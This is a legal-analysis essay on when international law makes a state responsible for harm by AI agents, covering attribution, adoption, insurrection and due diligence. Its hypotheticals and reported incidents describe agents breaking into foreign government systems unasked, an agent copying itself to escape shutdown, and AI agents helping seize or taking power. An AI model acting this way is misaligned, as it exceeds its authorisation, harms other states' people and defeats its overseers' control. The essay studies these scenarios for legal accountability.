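Suppose the Dutch government pays 40% of the cost of training a Rotterdam company's model, lets the company use a public supercomputer and has a government laboratory test the model before release. The company then uses an agent running on the model to research shipping prices, and the agent breaks into Ghana's customs database and corrupts thousands of records.

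Ghana could not attribute the break-in to the Netherlands on these facts. The Dutch government gave money, equipment and technical help, which is less support than the United States gave the contras, and it had no part in the research on shipping prices. The result would be the same even if the government had paid the full cost.

The case is more uncomfortable if the laboratory had found that the model tended to break into websites and the ministry told the company to release it anyway. The ministry then gave an instruction, but only to release the model. The Commentary requires the instruction, direction or control to relate to the allegedly wrongful conduct, and nobody instructed the company to enter Ghana's database. The ministry's knowledge would matter far more to a claim that the Netherlands had failed to prevent the harm.

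Ghana would have a stronger case if the ministry had made its next payment conditional on getting Ghana's customs data. That inducement is tied to a particular result, and together with a subordinate relationship it could amount to direction in Mačák's sense. If the data were not public, the ministry would also find it hard to argue that a break-in was unrelated to its request.

### A state that orders an operation

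Suppose Portugal's intelligence service hires a company in Porto to copy papers about fishing quotas from a server at Morocco's fisheries ministry. Officers choose the server, sit with the company's staff while its AI agent works, and can order them to stop. A claimant could not reasonably hope for a stronger link between the state and the company. Portugal's responsibility for what the agent does next still depends on how far the agent strays from its task.

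If the agent switches off the server's security logs to avoid detection and accidentally crashes Morocco's system for licensing fishing boats, the crash is probably attributable to Portugal because it happened while the agent was doing what the officers wanted, even though nobody asked for it. The agent might also find that the papers are not on the server and take them from an adviser's home computer, which is a different target but part of the same mission. If the officers had forbidden the agent to enter other computers, Morocco would do better to rely on effective control, because under that test breaching an instruction does not prevent attribution.

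The agent might instead copy itself onto computers at a Moroccan university so that the company cannot shut it down. This copying has nothing to do with fishing quotas, so Portugal could argue that the agent clearly exceeded its mission. Portugal would probably succeed unless its officers noticed the copies and kept the operation going because the agent was still sending useful papers. Morocco could then argue that the copies had become part of the operation.

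Portugal might also argue that it had not assumed the risk of unlawful conduct by outsiders. But that principle covers lawful instructions, and an order to break into a foreign government's server may itself be unlawful. The Commission did not say how much risk a state assumes when its instructions are unlawful. It would be odd, though, to give that state the same protection as one that ordered a routine security check.

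Mačák gives the example of a company that a state hires for a one-off assessment of weaknesses in government networks. If the employees use their access to attack another state, they clearly exceed their instructions and the hiring state is not responsible. The ICTY was stricter on states that assign lawful tasks. It gave the example of a private detective whom a state asks to protect a foreign diplomat, but who seriously mistreats the diplomat instead. The tribunal thought the state would be responsible, by analogy with a state's responsibility for officials who exceed their authority.

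Under the tribunal's approach, Chile would have a strong claim against Canada over the hospital shutdown, even if the vendor's staff had operated the model and Canada had asked only for network defence. But the Commission took the narrower view in its Commentary, published two years after the tribunal's judgment.

### Government ties in the United States and China

Governments already have close ties to leading AI developers. In July 2025 the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A contract to supply or develop AI does not give a state control over everything the supplier does, but officials could use one to give instructions under Article 8, for example by ordering a company to run an agent against a particular foreign network.

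AI companies also have ties to the US government through testing and personnel, but the following arrangements would not count as state control over the companies. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as reserve officers, including Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer. Belgrade's payments to Bosnian Serb officers did not make them organs of the Yugoslav state, and by the same reasoning a reserve commission does not make OpenAI an organ of the United States. An executive's own work as an army officer, however, could be attributed to the United States.

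Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 is evidence against complete dependence. The company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. A company that can refuse its government in this way is more obviously independent of it than the Bosnian Serb leaders were of Belgrade. Such pressure might still count as direction if a company gave in and carried out a specific operation the government wanted.

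Chinese law gives the state more influence. Article 7 of the 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Like the potential control in *Nicaragua*, this duty makes a state instruction more plausible but does not prove that the state gave one. The United States can also compel companies to act. For example, the Defense Production Act lets the president require them to give priority to certain government orders.

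Chinese state bodies also invest in AI developers. In 2021 a state-backed entity took a 1% stake in a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, with the right to appoint a director. Zhipu, which develops large language models, raised money from state-backed investors in several cities in 2025. As with the Iranian oil company, a claimant would have to show that the state had used its stake or board seat to bring about the conduct. Mačák similarly concluded that reported Chinese government funding and training for universities allegedly involved in cyberattacks would not satisfy the effective control test, even if the reports were accurate.

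If the Medicare agent had belonged to ByteDance or Zhipu, Australia could have cited China's intelligence law and the state's shareholdings. It would still have needed evidence connecting the state to the intrusion itself, such as a ministry's request for Australian health data or an official supervising the agent's work.

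## Can a state take on an AI's conduct after the event?

Attribution under Articles 4, 5 and 8 depends on the actor's position when the harm happened. If an AI company had no public powers and no link to the state at that time, its conduct remains private under those rules. *State Outsourcing of Information Operations* (Opinio Juris, 2025) finds the complete dependence test unclear, then considers whether Article 11 could make up for the weakness of the other rules.

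Under Article 11, private conduct becomes an act of the state if the government "acknowledges and adopts the conduct in question as its own", and only to the extent that it does so. This suits misaligned AI better than Article 8 does, because the text refers only to "conduct", not to a person or group, so a claimant can avoid some of the argument about whether a machine can act. The state also need not have controlled the AI at the time. The International Law Commission accepted that a state may take responsibility for conduct it disapproved of, tried to prevent and deeply regretted, provided it clearly shows that it intends to, so a government could adopt an AI's break-in even if no human had wanted it.

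Few governments would volunteer to take on an AI's conduct. Disputes are more likely to arise when a government has said or done something short of accepting responsibility, and the victim argues that it amounts to acceptance.

### More than approval

The state must both acknowledge the conduct, by identifying it, and adopt it, by treating it as its own. The Commission required this to be clear and unequivocal, but allowed a court to infer it from the state's actions as well as its statements. Chen and colleagues are stricter and look for an explicit position at the highest level of government.

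A state does not take on conduct merely by approving of it. Governments often comment on harm done to other states, and the Commission did not want every approving remark to create responsibility. Ireland takes a looser view in its 2023 position on cyber operations, which CCDCOE's *Attribution* reproduces. Ireland agrees that the state must essentially take ownership of the act, but thinks that support, approval or even acquiescence might show that it has. A claimant could cite this position, although it is hard to reconcile with the Commentary.

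Adoption makes the act the state's, but a court must still decide whether the act was wrongful under the adopting state's obligations, not the original actor's. An AI company's intrusion might therefore breach no international obligation when it happens, but could breach one of the state's if the state adopts it.

### The embassy in Tehran

In the leading case, *Diplomatic and Consular Staff* (1980), the International Court of Justice divided the Iran hostage crisis into two phases.

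On 4 November 1979 militants attacked the American embassy in Tehran, overran it in about three hours and took the staff hostage. No police officer or official intervened. The International Court of Justice did not attribute the attack to Iran, because there was not enough evidence that any state body had told the militants to carry it out. Ayatollah Khomeini, Iran's leader, reportedly telephoned them that evening to congratulate them. The Court held that neither this nor later official approval changed the fact that the attack had begun independently of the state. Iran was still responsible for a separate wrong, its own failure to protect the embassy.

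The second phase began once the militants held the building. Iran's foreign minister said on 5 November that the government endorsed and supported their action. Khomeini refused to tell them to leave, yet on 6 November he ordered another group out of the Iraqi consulate in Kermanshah. The next day he forbade officials to meet American envoys. He then announced a policy of keeping the embassy occupied and the staff hostage to put pressure on the United States, and other Iranian authorities complied.

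The Court held that this approval, together with the decision to perpetuate the situation, turned the continuing occupation and detention into acts of Iran. The militants were doing much the same thing as before, but the state had now decided to continue the occupation and was using it for its own ends.

### A pardon in Baku

The European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Makuchyan and Minasyan v. Azerbaijan and Hungary* (2020) shows how strongly a state can approve of an act without adopting it. In February 2004, R.S., an Azerbaijani officer attending a NATO-sponsored English course in Budapest, killed a sleeping Armenian officer with an axe, then tried to break into the room of another, Hayk Makuchyan. A Hungarian court sentenced R.S. to life in prison, with no possibility of release for 30 years.

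Hungary sent R.S. home to Azerbaijan in August 2012 to serve the rest of his sentence. Azerbaijan's president pardoned him the same day, and the defence minister promoted him to major at a public ceremony the day after. The state also gave him a flat and eight years' back pay. The president's website had a section for letters of appreciation about him.

The European Court first found that R.S. had acted privately, because he had decided on the killing himself, at night and outside training hours. It then assumed, without deciding, that Article 11 could guide its reading of the right to life. It had no doubt that Azerbaijan had approved and endorsed the crimes, but it was not convinced that Azerbaijan had clearly and unequivocally adopted them as its own. The rewards could also be read as compensation for a trial that Azerbaijan, without justification, regarded as flawed. The applicants had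 supported this reading by pointing out that Azerbaijani law provides such benefits for people who have been wrongly prosecuted.

The European Court of Human Rights voted six to one to reject the claim that Azerbaijan was responsible for the killing. Pinto de Albuquerque disagreed on this point in a *Partly Dissenting Opinion* (2020). But the judges unanimously found that Azerbaijan had breached its own duty to enforce the sentence. A state can therefore lose a case over what it did after a crime without becoming responsible for the crime itself.

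The majority reads the promotion generously, and concedes that there is little case law on Article 11 and that the law may develop. For now, though, the judgment is a serious obstacle for anyone who relies on a government's enthusiasm to establish attribution. The majority also distinguishes the Tehran case without explaining the difference in much detail. One obvious difference is that the killing was over, whereas Iran could have ended the occupation and chose to prolong it.

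### From praise to takeover

An AI case could fall anywhere between these two judgments. For example, an Indonesian company asks its AI agent to forecast palm oil prices, and the agent breaks into the network of Malaysia's plantations ministry. It copies new files every night. Nobody at the company wants this, and no Indonesian official knows about it until Malaysia complains.

If Indonesia's trade minister praises the company's ingenuity, that is only approval. A tax break and a presidential award for the engineers would look more like adoption, but R.S. received a promotion, a flat and eight years' pay, and his conduct was still not attributed to the state. Malaysia could cite Ireland's reading of Article 11, but would be unwise to rely on it alone.

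The answer is less clear if the company gives the files to Indonesia's trade ministry, which uses them in talks on export quotas. Chen and colleagues write that passively benefiting from private conduct is not adoption. The European Court also quotes a Yugoslavia tribunal decision about a suspect whom unknown people seized in Yugoslavia and took to Bosnia, where he came into the custody of SFOR, the NATO-led peacekeeping force. The tribunal found that SFOR had no part in the seizure and had only done its job by handing him over to prosecutors.

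The trade ministry is less innocent than SFOR, because it has no mandate to collect stolen files. But using the files would not by itself make the break-in an act of Indonesia. The use is Indonesia's own conduct, and Malaysia could challenge it directly if it breached an obligation. If the ministry asked the company to leave the agent running for another week, the request would be an instruction under Article 8, and the copying that followed would be attributable to Indonesia without any need for Article 11.

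Malaysia might next ask Indonesia to have the agent shut down. If Indonesia refused, saying that it had no legal power over the company or needed to preserve evidence, the refusal would be, at most, a failure to stop private harm. If Indonesia's president instead announced that the agent would stay in the network until Malaysia gave way on quotas, the case would closely resemble Khomeini's policy. Adoption plausibly begins when a government that could end the intrusion decides to keep it going for its own purposes.

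Few presidents would be that candid, so Malaysia would have to look for conduct that is hard to explain except as adoption. Its case would be stronger if Indonesia had ordered the same company's agent out of a Thai network within a day, much as Khomeini had the Iraqi consulate cleared, and stronger still if Indonesia's cyber agency had blocked Malaysia's attempts to cut the agent off. Chen and colleagues cite the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*'s suggestion that a state may adopt a private operation by using its cyber capabilities to shield it. The blocking would also be Indonesia's own act, so Malaysia could complain about it even if the adoption argument failed.

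Finally, Indonesia's intelligence service might take over the company's servers and run the agent itself. From then on, the copying is the conduct of a state organ under Article 4. Malaysia would need Article 11 only for what the agent did before the takeover, and the takeover alone does not settle whether Indonesia adopted that earlier conduct as its own. The service may have kept the agent running for two days to find out what it had stolen. If the service was still using the agent to collect files a year later, that explanation would no longer be credible.

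### How far back adoption reaches

Most of the compensation could depend on how far back the state's adoption of the conduct reaches. If the agent wiped Malaysia's plantation records on its first night and only copied files afterwards, an adoption that covered only later conduct would entitle Malaysia to little compensation.

The Tehran case leaves open whether a state's adoption of conduct covers what happened before the adoption. The International Law Commission noted that the answer made no difference there, because Iran was already responsible for failing to protect the embassy. The Commission thought there was good reason to backdate an adoption that is unequivocal and unqualified. Backdating avoids a gap in responsibility for what is really one continuing act. The Commission relied on the *Lighthouses* arbitration, in which Crete had breached a concession agreement while it was an autonomous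 part of the Ottoman Empire. Greece later acquired the island, and endorsed and continued the breach. Partly for that reason, the tribunal held Greece liable for the breach, even though Crete had started it.

Article 11 also allows a state to adopt only part of the conduct. Indonesia could accept responsibility only for the copying from 1 March onwards, and a well-advised government would probably do so. If Indonesia said nothing and kept the agent running, Malaysia could argue that Indonesia had adopted the whole intrusion. But silence is rarely unqualified acceptance of earlier conduct, so the wiped records would be the weakest part of Malaysia's claim.

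Adoption can also establish responsibility when there is too little evidence to do so under Article 8. In May 1960 a group of Israelis captured Adolf Eichmann, a leading organiser of the Holocaust, in Buenos Aires and held him in a private house before he was flown to Israel for trial. Israel's foreign minister, Golda Meir, called them a "volunteer group" and neither admitted nor denied that the government was involved. The captors may have been acting on the government's instructions all along, and the Commission used the case to show that later adoption can resolve such doubts. Malaysia might similarly suspect that Indonesian officials ordered the break-in. If Indonesia clearly adopted the break-in as its own, Malaysia would no longer have to prove the order.

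### No adoption in the Medicare case

The Medicare intrusion was over long before OpenAI noticed it, so the American government had no continuing situation to prolong. The government could adopt the intrusion only through a later statement or act that clearly accepted the conduct as its own, and nothing reported so far amounts to one.

OpenAI's apology does not make the conduct attributable to a state, because a company cannot adopt conduct on a state's behalf. Australia has directed its complaint at the company. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Albanese told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that he was disappointed by how slowly the company had disclosed the breach.

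American officials could protect OpenAI, as Azerbaijan protected R.S., without the United States taking on the intrusion as its own conduct. For example, they could call the intrusion harmless or refuse to help an Australian prosecution. If the United States paid for the clean-up as a gesture to an ally, Australia might call the payment an acceptance of responsibility, but a sentence in the covering letter denying responsibility would probably defeat that argument.

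### Rebels who win

Article 10 also attributes to a state conduct that was private when it happened. If an insurrectional movement becomes a country's new government or founds a new state, its conduct during the struggle is attributed to that state. If the movement fails, its acts remain private unless another rule attributes them to a state.

The International Law Commission based the rule on continuity, since the organisation that fought the old government now runs the country. It would be anomalous if the new regime could escape responsibility for what it did to gain power. In the *Bolívar Railway* case of 1903, a claims commission held that a nation is responsible for a successful revolution "from its beginning". The movement's legitimacy is irrelevant. But the continuity must be real and substantial, so a peace deal that gives a few rebels seats in the cabinet does not make the state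 responsible for the rebellion.

Chen and colleagues accept that Article 10 may cover cyber operations by revolutionaries who later take power. Applying the article to AI agents goes further than that, and the rest of this discussion is conjecture.

Suppose a telecoms magnate and thirty followers seize a capital with the help of several thousand AI agents, which lock ministers out of their networks and steal money from a bank in Singapore to fund the operation. The magnate then governs the country. If Article 10 applies, the theft becomes an act of that state, and it makes little difference whether a court regards the agents as tools or as part of the movement.

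A court would probably apply the rule. The new government's best objection is that thirty people are not an insurrectional movement. The Commission referred to a 1977 treaty on civil wars as a guide to the term, and that treaty covers organised armed groups under responsible command that control enough territory for sustained military operations. The magnate's group held no territory until it won and fought no battles. But the treaty is only a guide, and it would be odd if a regime avoided responsibility because AI had let it win quickly.

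If a sitting president used AI agents to cancel an election and stay in office, attribution would not require Article 10, because the president is already an organ of the state. The position is less clear for serving officers who stage a coup. Their acts may be attributable under Articles 4 and 7, and Article 10(3) leaves that possibility open.

If some of the magnate's agents were misaligned and also copied themselves into a Korean data centre for their own ends, Korea would have to show that the copying was the movement's conduct, because Article 10 covers the conduct of the movement as such, not what individual members do in their own capacity. The new government would argue that the agents had been acting for themselves.

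An AI that took power with no human backers would be a harder case. The word "movement" does not obviously exclude it, and a large group of agents could be organised enough to provide continuity between the struggle and the government that followed. Its lack of a popular mandate would not matter, because the rule applies regardless of a new government's legitimacy. On the other hand, the Commission started from the idea that a movement's members are private individuals, and "responsible command" is hard to apply to software. *Bolívar Railway* also justified the rule by saying that a successful revolution represented a changing national will from the start, whereas an AI's takeover would represent at most the AI's own will.

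A court that followed the Commentary closely would probably not call such an AI a movement, but for most purposes it might not have to decide. The Commission treats the organs of a general de facto government as state organs under Article 4, so if ministries and police forces kept working under the AI's orders, their conduct would be attributable to the state anyway. Article 10 would matter for the harm the AI did while taking power. If it applied, the state would owe reparation, and the cost would fall on a population that had never supported the takeover, as can happen after a human revolution.

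## Is a state responsible for failing to prevent harm by a private AI?

If no attribution rule covers a company's AI agent, the injured state can still argue that the other government's officials should have prevented the harm and did not. The agent's act stays private, and the court attributes only the officials' failure to the state. That attribution is easy because regulators and ministries are state organs under Article 4.

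The International Court of Justice (ICJ) distinguished a state's own failure to regulate from the conduct of private companies in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. Some participants had argued that a state is not responsible for greenhouse gases that private companies emit. The Court replied that states have a duty to regulate those companies, and that the conduct attributed to the state is its own "failure to exercise regulatory due diligence". The question of attributing the companies' conduct to the state therefore "does not arise". The wrongful act is the state's breach of its duty, not the emission itself.

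A court judges due diligence by the state's effort, not by the result. *Establishing state responsibility in the absence of effective government* (Varga, 2020) calls the private act a "catalyst event" that triggers the state's responsibility for its own omission.

The climate opinion is not binding, and according to a University of Auckland commentary, the Court paid relatively little attention to private actors overall. But the Court had used the same reasoning much earlier, when it held Iran responsible for failing to protect the American embassy in 1979, even though the militants' initial attack was not attributable to Iran.

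### What the injured state must prove

Australia would need to show that the United States had a duty covering this kind of harm, and that officials knew or should have known of the risk, could have done something about it, and failed to take reasonable steps.

The usual starting point for the duty is the Court's 1949 judgment in *Corfu Channel*. Two British destroyers had struck mines in Albanian waters in October 1946, and dozens of sailors died. The Court did not establish who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania, which kept a close watch on the strait, must have known about the minefield and gave the ships no warning. The Court said a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for "acts contrary to the rights of other States".

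That sentence is broad enough to cover a data centre, but the International Court of Justice has been careful about generalising from it. In its 2007 ruling on Serbia's duty to prevent genocide, the Court relied on the Genocide Convention and expressly declined to decide whether states have a general obligation to prevent others from breaching international law. No comparable treaty requires governments to prevent break-ins by AI agents, so Australia would have to rely on customary international law.

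The 2007 judgment is more helpful to claimants on the question of knowledge. The duty to act arises as soon as a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk, even if the harm is not certain. The Court rejected the claim that Serbia was complicit because nobody had proved that Serbia knew of the decision to kill the men of Srebrenica. But Serbia could hardly have been unaware of the serious risk once Bosnian Serb forces had decided to take the enclave, and this was enough for a breach of the duty to prevent.

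States differ greatly in their capacity to prevent harm. The Court considered Belgrade's distance from the events and the strength of its political, military and financial ties to the killers. A state must also stay within international law when it intervenes. A government can inspect an AI company in its own capital and order it to switch an agent off, but it can't send police to seize a server in Brazil to which the agent has copied itself. If the company has published the model for anyone to download, the government has little influence over it afterwards, and should have taken most of the reasonable steps before the release.

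The ICJ's climate opinion gives the fullest account of reasonable steps. It requires states to have laws, administrative procedures and enforcement, and to be vigilant in making them work. The standard becomes more demanding as harm becomes more likely or more serious, and as scientific knowledge improves. If readily available technology can deal with a risk, states should use it. They must also seek the information they need to assess the risk, so a government would not improve its position by closing its testing laboratory to avoid finding out. These are rules of environmental law, so applying them to AI is an analogy, though a fairly natural one.

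When the Rotterdam company's agent corrupted Ghana's customs records, Ghana could not attribute the break-in to the Netherlands, even if the ministry had ordered the model's release despite the government laboratory's warning. On the same facts, however, Ghana would have a strong claim that the Netherlands failed to exercise due diligence. The warning gave the government actual knowledge of the risk, and the ministry used the government's considerable influence as a major funder to get the model released. Ghana would still have to establish that the duty covers corrupted data.

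### Uganda and the rebels

The ICJ (2005) considered both attribution and vigilance in a case about the war in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Ugandan forces fought there unlawfully from August 1998 to June 2003, and Uganda supported several rebel groups. The Court found no credible evidence that Uganda had created and controlled one of them, the Congo Liberation Movement, so that group's conduct was not attributable to Uganda.

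Because Ugandan troops occupied the district of Ituri, Uganda was responsible there for any lack of vigilance in preventing abuses by others, including rebels acting on their own account. In *Armed Activities (Judgment)* (2022), on compensation, the ICJ recalled that Uganda had not breached any duty of vigilance over the rebels outside Ituri. Congo therefore could not recover for the rebels' acts themselves, but it could still claim for damage that Uganda's unlawful support had directly caused.

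Uganda's duty of vigilance thus came from its control of territory, and backing a group elsewhere did not create one. This helps a claimant in an AI case, because the United States controls California at least as firmly as Uganda controlled Ituri. Whether OpenAI had government contracts would hardly matter. The analogy is weaker on the content of the duty, because the law of occupation specifically requires an occupier to protect the people living under its rule, and Australians do not live under American rule.

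### What a claimant gives up

A state that fails to prevent harm commits a different and less serious wrong than a state that causes it. The difference affects the defences available to the state and what it owes.

| | If the break-in is the state's act | If the state failed to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| The state's wrong | Breaking into the database | Letting a dangerous model into use |
| Does taking care excuse it? | Usually not | Yes |
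| Injury it must repair | Whatever the break-in caused | Whatever its failure caused |

If the Dutch laboratory had tested the model thoroughly and found nothing, and the ministry had required the company to monitor it, the Netherlands would have met its duty even if the agent had still broken into Ghana's database. Ghana would then get nothing from the Netherlands under that duty. This is a weakness of the duty when applied to misaligned AI, because the most damaging failures may be the ones that careful testing misses. Boutin raises the possibility of strict liability for military AI, which could make a state responsible despite its care, but accepts that states would have to adopt new rules. Some writers would go further and treat a lack of diligence as a reason to attribute the private act itself to the state, but this is also a proposal and not current law.

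A claim may also have to wait until harm occurs. In 2007 the Court held that a state breaches the duty to prevent genocide only if genocide actually happens. By analogy, a government that recklessly allowed the release of untested agents would not breach a duty of that type until one of them caused harm. The climate opinion leaves more room for an earlier claim, because a state can breach a duty to regulate without having caused damage, but no compensation would be due without damage.

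### Bosnia got a declaration and Congo got money

Even a claimant that proves a breach may receive no compensation. Bosnia proved that Serbia had done nothing to prevent the Srebrenica massacre, in which more than 7,000 people were killed. The Court found that Serbia had breached its duty without having to decide whether an effort to prevent the massacre would have worked. But it could award compensation only if it was sufficiently certain that such an effort would have averted the genocide. It was not, so it declared the breach but awarded no compensation.

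In 2022 the Court treated Congo very differently, requiring Uganda to prove that a particular injury in Ituri had not resulted from its lack of vigilance. If Uganda couldn't, it owed reparation, even for the conduct of third parties. Lieber Institute's *The ICJ’s Armed Activities Reparations Judgment* describes this as going "a step further" than recalling the duty of vigilance. The total award, reported in Fietta's *ICJ Awards Democratic Republic of the Congo US$ 325 million for Damage*, covers all of Uganda's breaches, including killing and looting by its own soldiers.

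Uganda asked for the same treatment as Serbia. The ICJ refused because the 2007 judgment concerned only the duty in the Genocide Convention, while Uganda's case concerned an occupation. Australia might argue that a government has more control over its own territory than an occupier has over someone else's, so it too should have to disprove causation. That argument is reasonable, but I don't expect it to succeed under the existing case law.

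 The Court tied the reversal to occupation, and in the climate opinion it repeated that causation "cannot be presumed".

Whether the ordinary rule defeats a claim for compensation depends largely on which step the state failed to take. A warning from Albania would very probably have kept the British ships out of the minefield. If the Dutch ministry had blocked the release, the Rotterdam company could not lawfully have used the model on shipping prices, and Ghana's records would probably be intact. It is much harder to show that a general AI safety law would have stopped a particular agent on a given night.

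A state in breach must still perform its duty, in addition to paying any compensation it owes. The ICJ thought that ending a breach may require a government to revoke the laws or administrative measures that constitute it. A country worried about harm from future AI agents could find an order to regulate them more useful than compensation. But an injured state can't count on also getting assurances that the breach won't be repeated, since the Court refused Bosnia's request for them in 2007.

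### Does the duty cover harm to data?

Mines, massacres and plunder are physical harms, as were the fumes in the 1941 *Trail Smelter* arbitration between the United States and Canada, the source of the environmental duty. That tribunal also required a case "of serious consequence". The International Law Commission's 2001 draft articles on preventing cross-border harm from hazardous activities cover only harm through physical consequences. A government defending itself could therefore argue that the environmental cases are irrelevant to stolen files.

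The wording of *Corfu Channel*, however, suggests that the duty also covers non-physical harm, because it refers to other states' rights and does not mention physical damage. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* treats the duty as applying to cyber operations with serious adverse consequences for another state's rights, even if those consequences are not physical. But it rejects a general duty to take preventive measures against operations that nobody has yet planned. On this view, a government must deal with an intrusion it knows about, but need not regulate AI companies in advance.

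Governments disagree about whether states have a binding duty to prevent such harm. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed that states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for wrongful cyber acts, but listed this among voluntary norms. Australia has said that a state that knows of such an act and can end it should take reasonable steps to do so. The United States told the UN in 2021 that it had not found the state practice and legal conviction needed to make due diligence a general obligation. The two governments in the Medicare case would therefore start by disagreeing about whether the duty exists.

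The broader reading of the duty seems better. Shutting down a hospital's records can kill patients, just as a mine can kill sailors, and it would be strange if the duty depended on whether the damage began in a computer. That reading still requires serious harm, which the Medicare intrusion probably did not cause.

### What American officials knew before June 2026

American officials had no realistic chance to stop the Medicare intrusion while it was happening, because even OpenAI did not discover it until 11 August. Australia would have to argue that, before 18 June, American officials knew or should have known of a serious risk that an agent like this one would break into a foreign government's systems without being asked.

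Staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had access to OpenAI's major new models, may well have known that the models could hack. But a model that can hack on request will not necessarily hack when a researcher asks about spending on medicines. The access agreement also may not have covered the agent, which was internal.

The spring incident, in which OpenAI agents hijacked a German website, is better evidence because those agents also did something nobody had asked for. It helps Australia only if officials had heard about it, or should have, before 18 June. The compromise of Hugging Face in July came too late to help. Unless new documents show that officials were warned earlier, a court would probably find that the United States had not breached any duty in June, however it resolved the disputes over the duty and the seriousness of the harm.

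Australia might have a narrower complaint about the 30 days between OpenAI's discovery and its email to Services Australia. If the company told American officials during that time and they did not pass the news on, the case would slightly resemble Albania's silence about the minefield, because other intruders could still find the weakness in the portal. But the mines were in Albanian waters, whereas the weakness was in Australia's own system, and nobody has reported that American officials knew.

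### The next incident

Ignorance will be a much weaker defence from now on. Suppose that in May 2027 another American company's research agent, again running without the usual safeguards, alters records in Japan's pension system, and 20,000 people miss a payment. The break-ins of 2026 will have been public for months by then, so American officials should normally have learned of the risk, even if no one briefed them.

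Japan would then focus on what the United States had done since September 2026. If regulators had required companies to keep such agents away from the open internet, check their activity promptly and report intrusions, and one agent had still evaded these controls, the United States would probably have met its duty. If regulators had done nothing, the United States would have trouble defending itself. It could not easily argue that monitoring was impractical, because OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion by reviewing its own records.

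Past incidents might also help Japan prove causation. They show which precautions were missing, so Japan could argue that a specific rule would have stopped this agent. One such rule would keep agents without safeguards off the open internet, and an agent that complied with it could not have reached the pension system. The argument would be weaker if the agent had caused a kind of harm that no earlier incident had suggested, such as manipulating the price of wheat through lawful trades.

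## What evidence would tie an AI's act to a state?

If OpenAI had said nothing about the Medicare intrusion, Services Australia would have had only the traces on its own server, which might not have shown whether the intruder was a criminal, a research agent or a foreign intelligence service. The International Law Commission left evidence and the burden of proof out of the Articles, so the rules on proof come from courts and government statements.

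### Who must prove it, and how firmly

Before the International Court of Justice, the party that asserts a fact must prove it. In a case against the United States, Australia would therefore have to prove that American officials instructed or controlled OpenAI. Some writers would reverse this burden of proof in cyber disputes, because the state where an operation began is better placed to find out what happened. Chen and colleagues find no such reversal in current law. The group's Chinese members cite the UN experts' 2015 report, which said that signs that an operation came from a state's territory may not be enough to attribute it to that state.

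In the genocide case decided in 2007, Bosnia argued for proof on the balance of probabilities, and Serbia for proof that left no room for reasonable doubt. The Court set a standard much closer to Serbia's. It held that charges of exceptional gravity require evidence that is "fully conclusive", and that in a genocide case this standard applies to attribution as well as to the killings. For the claim that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide, the Court required "a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation", which seems slightly easier to meet.

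An accusation of reading files on a statistics portal is not a charge of exceptional gravity, so Australia would probably face a lower standard of proof, although nobody can say exactly which. Awkwardly, this means a victim needs better evidence as the harm gets worse. If an agent shut down a national power grid and hundreds of people died, the victim might have to prove a state's involvement almost to the criminal standard, possibly after losing many of its own records in the blackout.

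### Inference and the blacked-out records

The Court makes some allowance for a claimant whose evidence lies in another state's territory. In *Corfu Channel*, Britain had no direct proof that Albania knew about the minefield, so the Court let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence. But Albania's control of its waters did not shift the burden of proof, and the inference established only Albania's knowledge. Britain had also alleged that Yugoslav ships laid the mines with Albania's collusion, and the Court found the evidence too weak for such a serious charge. Territorial control is therefore likely to help a claimant show that officials knew about a dangerous AI, but much less likely to help show that they gave it a target.

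Serbia had produced records of its Supreme Defence Council but blacked out passages that it said were military secrets. Bosnia asked the Court to demand the full text and argued that Serbia's refusal to provide it should reverse the burden of proof on attribution. The Court did not demand the text or reverse the burden. It observed that Bosnia already had extensive evidence, much of it from the Yugoslavia tribunal, and said only that it had "not failed to note" Bosnia's suggestion that the Court could draw its own conclusions.

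Vice-President Al-Khasawneh wrote in a dissent that the Court should have required the unedited documents, according to a summary in *Canadian Parliament Adopts Srebrenica Genocide Resolution*, from the Institute for Research of Genocide Canada. That seems right, because a state that can black out the decisive passage without consequence will do so.

### Litvinenko and Russia's silence

The European Court of Human Rights treated a government's silence very differently in *Carter v. Russia* (2021). Alexander Litvinenko, a former Russian intelligence officer, died in London in 2006 after someone poisoned him with polonium-210, a rare radioactive substance. No one produced a Russian order to kill him. His widow relied instead on traces of polonium found both at three London addresses that one suspect, Andrei Lugovoy, had used and on aircraft he had taken. She also cited a British public inquiry,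 which had found a "strong probability" that Lugovoy and Dmitri Kovtun were acting for the Russian state.

Russia replied that its own investigators had found no official involvement, but it refused to hand over their files. According to the human rights blog Strasbourg Observers (2021), this refusal breached Russia's duty to cooperate with the court and helped persuade the judges to admit the British inquiry as evidence. The Moscow Times (2021) reported that the judges found a "strong prima facie" case that the two men had acted under Russian direction or control. They pointed to the rare poison, the travel arrangements and the repeated attempts to administer the poison. Russia then had to give a convincing explanation. It did not try to show that the two men were part of a rogue operation, and the judges held its failure to explain against it.

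A government accused over an AI agent would likewise say that the agent went rogue. Under the reasoning in *Carter*, withholding the logs would count against a government that said this. But *Carter* applied the European Convention on Human Rights, and neither Australia nor the United States is a party to it. The widow also had a strong case, including the polonium evidence, before the court counted Russia's silence against it, and Australia has no comparable evidence.

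### What governments say about proof

The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states consent, so governments usually decide attribution for themselves. The European members of Chen's group think international law sets no particular standard of proof outside a court. The Chinese members think a government needs evidence above some threshold before it takes countermeasures, though they are unsure whether anyone can define that threshold.

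The official positions that Chen and colleagues collect are not much more precise. Germany refers to "a sufficient level of confidence" and the Czech Republic to "a sufficient degree of certainty". Estonia asks for reasonable rather than absolute certainty. Brazil warns that the difficulty of attributing cyber operations does not justify a lower standard of evidence. Chen and colleagues cite the Netherlands in support of a sliding scale, with harsher responses requiring stronger evidence.

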